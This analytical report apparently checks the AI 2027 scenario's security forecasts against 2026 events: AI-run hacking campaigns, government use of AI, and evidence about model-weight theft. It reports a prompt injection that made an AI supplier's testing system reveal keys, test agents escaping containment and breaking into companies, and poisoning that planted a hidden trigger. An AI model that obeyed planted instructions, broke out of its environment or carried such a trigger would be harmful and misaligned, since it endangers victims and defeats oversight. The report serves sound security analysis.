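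People built these workflows, read the results and carried out intrusions themselves. They got into an education technology company and a retailer, and the group obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also wrote that the group did hands-on work only against victims in China. That is consistent with the Southeast Asian theft only if the agents fetched those records largely by themselves.

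### One person, 42 targets

Several of the report's largest campaigns had no state backing. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, and the activist's agents did much of the searching and checking. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Claude also helped build a search engine, published on the dark web, that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement.

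Anthropic also described intrusions by people it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal network that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, agents did nearly all the work of copying over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies, which took about 34 hours.

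Anthropic concluded that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals, and *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) repeated the claim. The claim is convincing about the number of victims. The activist's campaign belongs in RAND's second class by people and time, one capable professional working for several weeks, but 14 break-ins would have been a lot for a single person. The claim is much weaker about difficulty. Party websites are easier targets than intelligence agencies, and RAND's strongest attackers stand out because they can get into well-defended networks and stay unnoticed for years. The comparison also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of how many people such campaigns used to need.

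### The cases beside GTG-1002

In the table, "confirmed" means that Anthropic described a successful break-in. The figure for the Russian group is a minimum. It counts the eight organisations whose mail the group copied and the three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers.

| Case | Who was behind it | Targets | Confirmed break-ins | What ran without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Chinese state group, high confidence | About 30 | A handful | 80 to 90% of the work, with people approving four to six critical steps per campaign |
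| GTG-20006 | Russian, consistent with Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 | At least 11 | Rebuilding malware, renewing stolen access |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, no sponsor named | About 50 | 3 | Flaw research, reconnaissance, collecting public material |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | At least 14 | Attacks lasting hours or days |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | No total given | Several companies, and through them the data of many customers | Nearly all of one large theft |

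The activist broke into a third of their targets, GTG-10007 into about 6%, and GTG-1002 into perhaps 10 to 17%. These rates reflect the targets more than the attackers' skill, since GTG-1002 went after large technology companies and banks. The Russian group's rate can't be calculated because the number of its targets is too uncertain.

It is also unclear whether hacking became more autonomous after GTG-1002. Anthropic gave no percentage for any of the 2026 cases, and its 2025 figure depended heavily on how it counted. But more of the work in 2026 clearly ran unattended, including scheduled jobs. The criminals and the activist left more to their agents than the Russian group did, perhaps because a spy service has more to lose if an agent is detected. The Russian group's operators still made each targeting decision. Anthropic warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people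 had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

The state and criminal hackers in these cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credited the safeguards on those two models. Zhipu's failure to copy Fable's hacking ability supports that explanation. The hackers may also have had little need for a stronger model, since they relied mostly on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems.

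### Artex and the breaches in Washington

By the summer of 2026, hackers could get a free tool that did much of what GTG-1002's framework could do. On 26 July a Chinese engineer published Artex, which uses AI agents to test a network's defences. Hackers soon used it in attacks, and the FBI dated the first malicious use to August or earlier. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the engineer withdrew the code on 8 October and said the attacks had nothing to do with him, but that copies and a paid edition remained in use. The FBI's alert of 13 November describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed about 67,000 people's data. It also cites Microsoft's finding that some intruders gained high-level access in under three hours.

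On 4 December the New York Times reported that US officials thought China-linked hackers were most likely behind recent breaches of American government networks (summarised in Constantin 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Officials tied Artex to break-ins at the Agriculture Department, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and a system used by the CIA and other spy agencies. They thought AI had let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, but it was unclear how significant the breaches were.

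The intelligence system was unclassified and held analysis of public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Reuters called the networks sensitive, and The Jerusalem Post changed this to "classified" in the headline of *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not verify the Times report. China routinely denies such accusations.

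Officials were "quite confident" that China-linked hackers had breached the intelligence system, and thought they had likely carried out the FBI breach too. The use of Artex alone cannot justify that confidence. Microsoft has said that Chinese state-aligned groups, including Salt Typhoon, use the tool, but anyone could download it for ten weeks and criminals have copies. Besides the officials, the Times had research from SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, on a server that the hackers appeared to rent. The evidence for a Chinese link is reasonable, but outsiders can check less of it than in the Midnight Blizzard case.

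Artex has no AI model of its own and works with whichever outside model its user connects. If an AI company closes the user's account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, the user can connect another model. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said the attackers were "trading off on stealth" and on depth for speed. In December Microsoft described a similarly fast attack with another tool, CyberStrikeAI. The attackers got into an internet provider's subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

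### From office work to agents

Google's reports show the same change over a longer period. In February 2026 Google still described state hackers as using Gemini mostly for research and routine work. One North Korean group collected information on jobs and salaries at defence companies, and another asked Gemini for technical help "multiple days a week", according to CyberScoop. Iran's APT42 used AI models to look for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

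In May Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI. It saw Chinese and North Korean groups strongly interested in using AI to find and exploit software flaws, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. SecurityWeek reports that Google later found a Chinese group experimenting with an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them. By November Google was describing attackers who deployed teams of autonomous agents. Google sells security services, but Anthropic, Microsoft and the FBI reported a similar shift.

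OpenAI also published misuse reports, though Martin found them less detailed than Anthropic's. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that leading AI models would transform hacking within months.

The security firm Hunt.io found that Chinese-speaking operators used commercial AI models in attacks on the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party and on Indonesia's foreign ministry, according to Security Arsenal. Bitdefender described seven remote-control programs, five of them new to researchers, that a group called SilkParasite had made for spying on Central Asian governments. Bitdefender had medium confidence that the group was linked to China, according to Lawfare's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*.

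SilkParasite also shows how AI can make attribution harder. Investigators have less shared code to match when a group can easily write new malware for each campaign. Anthropic adds that skill is no longer a reliable clue, because a lone criminal can now run an operation that looks like a large team's work. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder both to detect and to punish. The Midnight Blizzard case is a partial counterexample, because investigators could still identify the group by its choice of targets and its hotel Wi-Fi technique, even though its malware kept changing.

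### Misuse the companies could not count

The published cases can't show how much hacking with AI there was. As Martin pointed out, Anthropic did not say how many suspicious operations it found in all. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but one person can have many accounts. A propagandist in Bangladesh, one of the non-hacking cases in the September report, used 29. The number also leaves out everyone Anthropic did not catch.

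Some attackers make their misuse hard to catch by using stolen API keys. The activist worked for a month entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the requests in with the real owners' traffic. Such requests look to Anthropic as if they come from a paying customer with a good record. ShinyHunters affiliates similarly switched to a victim's keys as soon as they had stolen them.

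American companies see even less when hackers use other models. Deepwatch, a security firm, described a suspected Chinese state campaign in which DeepSeek's V4-Pro model did the reasoning while Claude Code ran the commands. Anthropic may have received only some of the campaign's requests, or none. A hacker who runs a downloaded model sends no requests to any AI company. Hackers may lose little capability by switching from Claude to such a model, since GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's hacking tasks.

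These gaps also bias the public record towards the companies that investigate and publish the most. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, objected that some press coverage would present the September report as a story about Claude's misuse, even though the public knew of the cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. He warned that companies would stop publishing such cases if nobody encouraged or required them to.

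### Who attacked AI companies

In *AI 2027*, Chinese and Russian spies want the leading company's models. The state campaigns documented in 2026 had other targets, mainly governments, diplomats, drone makers and software suppliers. Google saw no state-linked group directly attack leading models or AI products in the last quarter of 2025, according to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state backed hackers*. No campaign disclosed since then involved a state trying to steal an AI company's weights.

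The clearest attack on AI companies came from GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously stolen data from hotel-booking and financial companies and demanded money for it. The group planted instructions in an AI supplier's automated testing system, which then revealed the supplier's keys for several companies' models. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar methods. It tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed, and Anthropic's own systems were not breached.

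The criminals wanted to use the model, as did the hobbyists who gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could see this attack unusually clearly because the group used Claude to carry it out. If a state service used its own software to plan a theft of the same model, Anthropic would have no such record.

Such a service would still face modest defences. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were vulnerable to sophisticated state hackers, and two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The estimate nevertheless agrees with Anthropic's own statements about what it can withstand.

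AI 2027 places Russia's failed attempt to steal Agent-2 around February 2027, so that prediction cannot be checked yet. It dates China's preparations for its own theft to mid-2026, but those preparations are not observable. The lack of a known attempt is weak evidence that China had not begun to prepare.

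## 2025 to December 2026: the US government as user and protector of AI companies

In *AI 2027*, the US government becomes a bigger customer of OpenBrain in late 2026, though bureaucracy and purchasing rules slow it down. The government starts protecting the company only around the time of the theft in February 2027.

### The contracts of 2025

The Department of Defense was buying from the leading AI companies long before late 2026. In June 2025 it announced an award worth up to $200 million to OpenAI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that on 14 July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office split another $600 million evenly among Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, the office wanted to speed up the department's use of advanced AI and develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission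 areas". These aims could cover all three uses in the scenario (hacking, data analysis and research), but they don't confirm any of them.

Kelly (2025), who runs Google's federal business, wrote that the company's award built on long-standing work with the Pentagon. At the same time, xAI announced that any federal agency could now buy its products (Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, 2025).

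These awards came at least 15 months before late 2026, when the original text of *AI 2027* forecast that direct contracting would begin. The current text forecasts a significant increase in contracting. The verdict on that forecast is "not observable", because the $200 million is only the most the department may pay each company, and doesn't show how much it has paid or how fast spending grew in late 2026. Even the full amount would be less than 1% of the $35 billion in revenue that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain for 2026.

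### The dispute with Anthropic

The best documented obstacle to the military's use of AI was a disagreement over permitted uses. When Anthropic and the Defense Department renegotiated their contract in early 2026, the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The talks failed, and in February the department moved to cut ties with Anthropic and make its own suppliers do the same by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

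Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers, and the results differed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude, but Lin barred it from punishing Anthropic's unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

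On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had enough grounds to see a security risk in building Claude further into its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The news aggregator AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case.

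This dispute gives little support to AI 2027's forecast that bureaucracy and purchasing rules would slow integration. The department tried to end its business with Anthropic about seven months after awarding the contract. The scenario also has only one leading company, which wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch because only the executive branch could stop it. The department had three other suppliers with similar contracts, so it could do without Anthropic.

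### What agencies do with the models

The most specific claim about an agency's use of AI for hacking or defence comes from anonymous sources. On 19 April 2026 Axios reported, citing two people, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was using Claude Mythos Preview. One of them said that others in the NSA's parent department, which had blacklisted Anthropic, were using the model too. Anthropic had given access to about 40 organisations but named only 12.

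Axios could not establish what the NSA did with the model. Other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws. Reuters reported in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that Anthropic and the Pentagon had declined to comment and that it could not immediately verify the story. The NSA's British counterparts have said publicly that they have access through AISI.

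The US government's official statements are mainly about defence. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to help federal offices, states, rural hospitals and local utilities get AI tools to protect their systems. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The only part of the order that might go beyond defence is a general aim to cultivate "America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities".

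Using AI for defence is therefore official US policy. The NSA might also be using Mythos Preview to hack foreign targets, since spying is part of its job, but the Axios report is not evidence that it is.

### From Mythos Preview to the June order

In *AI 2027*, officials see Agent-2's hacking ability in February 2027, and AI then rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The US government's real reaction began ten months earlier, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The announcement alarmed federal officials and helped persuade the White House, which had resisted safety rules, to support some, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

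Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that by mid-April the White House was also discussing with Anthropic how to deploy Mythos Preview in government. On 17 April Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss possible deployment and the company's security practices. In a May letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), members of Congress asked the National Cyber Director for a plan to handle the large number of software flaws that such models would find.

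The government could already test unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements the companies signed in August 2024 with the body now called CAISI. CAISI later renegotiated these agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the same body under its old name, the US AI Safety Institute.

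Officials disagreed about whether testing should be compulsory. David Sacks, by then outside the White House but still influential, secured a voluntary system and a 30-day limit, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a covered model to other partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences.

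Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that only part of this is voluntary. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that a company can refuse access but can't refuse the label or contest the secret test behind it.

The order does not require AI companies to protect their weights. It mentions cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on the government's access to models that companies lend it. The President was responding to the danger that hackers would use powerful models before defenders were ready, whereas in AI 2027 he is worried about China stealing one. He also issued a national security memorandum on AI three days after the order, the law firm Paul, Weiss noted.

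### Pressure on releases

The administration soon went beyond voluntary testing. Around 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter restricting exports of its models. The two sides disagreed over a flaw that might let adversaries get past the model's safeguards, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The letter required export licences for Mythos and Fable, and was the first time the US had applied export controls directly to model weights, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

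This binding security measure limited whom Anthropic could serve but did not specify how the company should prevent theft. Rozenshtein, a law professor, criticised the letter as "standardless" and based on disputed technical facts. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration wanted to hurt Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Lin's ruling makes that suspicion more plausible, but it concerned a different measure by a different department. The restriction did not keep Fable from everyone for long, since Hugging Face's defenders tried to use a Fable model in July.

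OpenAI also came under pressure. According to RANE (2026), it confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that this should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the new system is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI's case supports that view, because the company accepted a limit on its release even though the June order gave officials no power to impose one.

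A White House official said on 3 August that the framework for voluntary testing was complete, according to The Next Web, but the administration would not publish it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in Washington the next day, according to Fortune (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered. Outsiders also could not tell whether it set security conditions for participating companies.

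### After the July incident

The White House's first public response to OpenAI's test agents breaking into Hugging Face was mild. An official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The following week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

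Members of Congress proposed stricter measures. Two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. Six others wanted security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner had proposed compulsory testing by the NSA before OpenAI named itself. In August a House member wanted to add rules on containing AI to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

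The proposal closest to the scenario was a bipartisan Senate bill in October. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Like the President in the story, the senators want to use the Defense Department's position as a customer, but beyond the reporting requirements their bill provides only voluntary guidance.

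Congress also had trouble getting information. In a letter of 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and expressed concern that it had failed to detect the attack as it happened. OpenAI replied to a separate set of questions from Representative Greg Casar on 31 August, but Casar called the answer insufficient because the company had not released its logs, according to a letter from his office.

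The incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS. If so, a company whose agents break into another business may not have to report it under any of those laws.

At the end of November, advocates were still arguing for the government to protect AI companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urged Washington to treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. In May, IAPS's *After Mythos* had proposed that the NSA offer AI developers and their data centres the voluntary help with detecting threats that it already gives other industries. This would involve the government much less than stationing intelligence staff on a company's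 security team.

| Step in the scenario | Scenario date | Closest real event | Real date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Defense Department begins to contract directly with the leading company (original text) | Late 2026 | Awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | June and July 2025 | Early |
| The department scales up those contracts significantly (current text) | Late 2026 | Ceilings of $200 million each, actual spending unknown | From June 2025 | Not observable |
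| Officials focus on a model's hacking ability | February 2027 | Reaction to Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Early |
| The President adds security requirements to the company's defence contract | February 2027 | Senate bill on reporting by AI contractors | October 2026 | Not due |
| Military and intelligence staff join the company's security team | February 2027, after the theft | Proposal for voluntary help from the NSA | May 2026 | Not due |

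The two predictions marked "not due" could still come true, but events have already happened in a different order than in AI 2027. Real officials had about ten months' more warning than the officials in the story, and they used much of that time to control who could use the strongest models.

### Attacks on a rival's AI work

In the story, the President also retaliates for the theft by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent. That step is not due until February 2027 either.

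It is unclear whether any government has acknowledged a cyberattack meant to slow a rival's AI work. Trump's June order contains no instruction to carry one out, but governments are unlikely to announce covert operations in published orders.

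## Which claims cannot be checked in December 2026

Outsiders cannot confirm or rule out many of the claims in *AI 2027* at the end of 2026, including those about covert sabotage. Some claims are about events forecast for 2027. Others have forecast dates that have passed, but only companies or governments hold the evidence. A few use terms so vague that more evidence would not settle them.

Some claims cannot be checked because the evidence is hidden, and others because the wording is loose. An inspector who could examine every AI company's servers and read both governments' secret files could find out whether China regularly receives research secrets from OpenAI, so that claim is clear even though its evidence is hidden. The inspector could not say whether OpenAI is at "SL3" without first deciding how many gaps an SL3 company may have.

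| Claim or term | Forecast date | Why nobody outside can check it |
|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2's weights | February 2027 | Not due |
| The US retaliates against DeepCent | From February 2027 | Not due |
| OpenBrain's weights reach SL4, then SL5 | May and December 2027 | Not due |
| OpenBrain is at 3.3 for weights and 2.4 for secrets | December 2026 | Not observable |
| OpenBrain has 10, then 20 compromised employees | December 2025 and 2026 | Not observable |
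| China constantly takes algorithmic secrets | Through 2026 | Not observable |
| Sabotage costs OpenBrain 1% and DeepCent 2% | December 2026 | Not observable |
| DeepCent's weights are slightly safer than OpenBrain's | December 2026 | Not observable |
| Unreleased models' hacking scores | December 2026 | Not observable, though public models set a minimum |
| "SL3", "robustly defend", "the most important 10 KB" | All dates | Too loosely defined |

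None of the six verdicts is meant for loosely worded claims. If a claim depends on a vague term, this report rates it "not observable" unless every reasonable meaning of the term gives the same answer. That exception applied when Anthropic admitted in August that it could not stop sophisticated insiders.

### When the 2027 dates arrive

Some claims about 2027 will still be uncheckable after their dates pass. If a state stole a leading model in February 2027, as forecast, outsiders would probably see no sign of it in March, and the verdict would change from "not due" to "not observable".

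Some of the theft's consequences would be easier to see than the theft itself. In the story, the US and China move military forces around Taiwan, and the US government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, so some of them lose their jobs. Thousands of people would notice either event. If neither happens in 2027, that will be stronger evidence against the scenario than the lack of a reported theft.

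The security levels predicted for 2027 are easier to refute than to confirm. A company's admission that it can't withstand a state shows that it is below SL5, but a claim to have reached SL5 is only weak evidence that it has.

### Spies, leaks and sabotage

If the leading company had an average of 15 compromised employees during 2026, midway between Dean's two figures, and each had a 5% chance of public exposure within a year, there would be a 46% chance that none would be exposed. A year without an exposed spy would therefore only halve the odds that Dean was right, compared with the company having no spies. Evidence can also take decades to appear. Dean based his rate on the Manhattan Project, and until 1995 the US government kept secret the decrypted Soviet messages that identified some of the project's spies.

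The evidence that China constantly takes secrets consists of attempts, old cases and opinions. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, cites OpenAI's report that the Chinese group SweetSpecter has sent targeted phishing messages to OpenAI staff since at least 2024. Mahmood concludes that campaigns like Linwei Ding's theft from Google are "no doubt underway". That is a reasonable guess, but phishing attempts don't show that anything leaked, and Ding's thefts ended in 2023.

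Sabotage on the scale Dean forecast would be almost impossible to detect, even from inside a company. He expressed the losses as percentages of the factor by which AI speeds up research, which he put at 2 for OpenBrain and 1.5 for DeepCent in December 2026. A 1% loss would lower OpenBrain's factor by 0.02, and a 2% loss would lower DeepCent's by 0.03. No published estimate of AI's effect on research is nearly that precise, and a loss that small would look like the effect of an ordinary bug.

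Dean expected minor attempts to corrupt training data in 2026. Such attempts would take little effort. Mahmood cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters. A Western researcher also planted a hidden trigger in DeepSeek's R1 by changing text on the open internet that the company was likely to collect. Mahmood thinks Chinese operatives would succeed if they tried this on American companies. These experiments show that such an attack is possible, but they don't show whether Chinese operatives have carried one out.

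Outsiders know even less about the defences of Chinese companies. According to Mahmood, DeepSeek's researchers have had to hand in their passports, which helps keep know-how in China but does not protect servers. Dean expected DeepCent's security to rise quickly because the Chinese state would merge the country's AI work around mid-2026. There was no visible merger that summer, when Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu were still running separate campaigns to copy Claude. The main reason for Dean's forecast therefore no longer holds, but the actual level of security remains unknown.

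Officials may already know some hacking scores that the public does not, because the US testing body CAISI has evaluated unreleased American models. Outsiders have no similar view of unreleased Chinese models.

### Three terms that evidence can't settle

The Financial Times' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the security newsletter attacksurfaceai, had described leading companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. All of them could be describing the same defences, because RAND described its classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum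 and gave no rule for how many SL3 measures a company can miss and still qualify. Dean's use of decimals, such as 3.3, makes the scale look more precise than it is.

It is also unclear what a single grade for a company refers to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the grade applies to the companies, not to their models. But a company can protect some models better than others, as OpenAI did when it moved one model's weights to restricted storage after the July incident. A thief needs only one copy, so the grade should depend on the worst-protected copy of a model worth stealing. Neither RAND nor Dean specified this.

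Dean defined "robustly defend" as a 95% chance of stopping an attempt. Nobody could measure that chance directly, because a company would have to stop 59 independent attempts in a row before an observer could be 95% confident that it stops at least 95% of them. RAND allows an SL3 attacker up to $1 million and several months, so the test could cost $59 million. An SL4 test could require 59 year-long operations and cost $590 million. The company would also fix whatever weaknesses the early attempts revealed, so later attempts would test different defences. An SL3 attempt could also come from either ten professional criminals or one resentful engineer, and the company's chances of stopping them might be very different.

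The "most important 10 KB" is the least precise of the three terms. Dean used the top 20 kilobytes in one place and the top 10 in another to define which employees have access to a month's most useful secrets. Someone has to rank the month's ideas by usefulness, and a company often learns which ideas were useful only after it has trained a model with them. Ideas also have no fixed length. One sentence confirming that a method works at full scale might help a rival more than the 50 pages that describe it.

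### Public claims that a state has taken a model

By early December 2026, no company or government had publicly said that a state had stolen the weights of a leading American model. The strongest claim is Mahmood's, that insiders at AI companies reportedly believe foreign states regularly steal such weights. Mahmood's paper relies on a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies and had interviewed employees of AI companies. The report also records a joke among researchers that their company is the leading Chinese AI lab because of all the spying.

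This is weak evidence of a theft. The claim reaches the public third-hand and names no company, model or date. Employees know how poor their company's defences are, but few would know whether a state had breached them. Gladstone AI had already concluded in 2024, after meeting insiders, that security at leading companies was badly inadequate, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

Some official accusations that sound like reports of stolen weights are about distillation. One is Kratsios's April memo, though the Washington Examiner's report on it said foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models. Another is the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, which KEYT described as putting more evidence behind such complaints.

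RAND counted one certain leak of a leading model and arguably a second, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, a French company. Both leaks became known because copies spread online. A spy service that stole a model would have good reason to keep its copy private, so the known leaks are a poor guide to how often states succeed in stealing models.

The copying campaigns are better evidence than the lack of an accusation. Alibaba would have had little reason to run a campaign to copy Claude if it already had Claude's weights, so it is less likely that Chinese companies have stolen copies of the models they were copying. The campaigns are weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence, which might not share a stolen model with a commercial company, and about models that American companies keep from the public, which are harder to copy this way.

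### What silence is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and a 20% chance that the public would know by now if it had. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a theft, and 20 of those thefts would be public. If no theft has become public, those 20 cases are ruled out. Of the 980 cases left, 80 involve a theft, or about 8%. Nearly two years without a public report since early 2025 should therefore barely change the analyst's estimate.

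The 20% is an assumption, but Dean's second poll suggests it is reasonable. The ten participants gave the US government a 46.9% chance of noticing a theft of weights within a month. If 43% of the thefts it noticed were then made public, the overall chance of a theft becoming public would be 20%. Even if the government announced every theft it noticed within a month, the lack of an announcement would lower the 10% estimate only to 5.6%. The poll asked about a theft in 2027, when the government might be watching more closely, so the chance for 2025 or 2026 could be lower. But the government has had longer than a month to notice any earlier theft.

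The next table shows how the estimate changes with other assumptions. The first column is the analyst's estimate before taking the silence into account.

| Estimate before | 5% chance a theft would be public | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 28.9% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The absence of a reported theft is strong evidence that none happened only if thefts nearly always become public. For it to lower the estimated probability of a theft from 10% to 1%, a theft would need about a 91% chance of being publicly known by now.

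The starting estimate matters more than the lack of public reports of a theft, and the only polling on it is thin. Most of the security professionals in Dean's first poll thought that a state would "most likely" steal a leading model before 2030, which implies a probability above 50%. If the probability was exactly 50% and the risk was constant from the poll in November 2024 until the end of 2029, the chance that a theft had happened by December 2026 would be about 24%, or lower if the risk grows over time. The lack of public reports lowers the 24% estimate to 20%.

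On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people put a 7% chance on someone confirming before 2027 that OpenAI's agents took model weights during the July incident (Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026)). That figure depends both on whether the agents took the weights and on whether anyone would confirm it in time, so the forecast implies at least a 7% chance that they took them.

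A company's silence is even weaker evidence that it wasn't breached if the company itself doesn't know. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that many AI labs still had security close to that of a university or startup, which left them open to "undetected compromise". Anthropic reviewed its own models in response to OpenAI's case and found that Claude had broken into three companies, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*. A spy service would try much harder than Claude to avoid leaving traces.

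### The break-in OpenAI did not announce

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's AI. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told all staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell law enforcement, because they did not think a foreign government was involved.

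The New York Times revealed the break-in on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting, citing two anonymous sources. OpenAI then told Business Insider that it had found and fixed the underlying flaw.

OpenAI's entire staff knew about this break-in, and it still took 15 months to become public. Far fewer people would know about a state's theft of weights, and some of them would hold security clearances that make talking about it a crime. The 15 months are better read as a low estimate of how long such a theft would stay secret. OpenAI concluded that the hacker had no link to a government. It may well have been right, but no outside investigator checked at the time.

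The case also shows how hard Dean's definition of stolen secrets is to apply. The hacker took design details from employees' discussions, the kind of material Dean had in mind, but perhaps not even OpenAI could say whether those details included a kilobyte of that month's most useful ideas.

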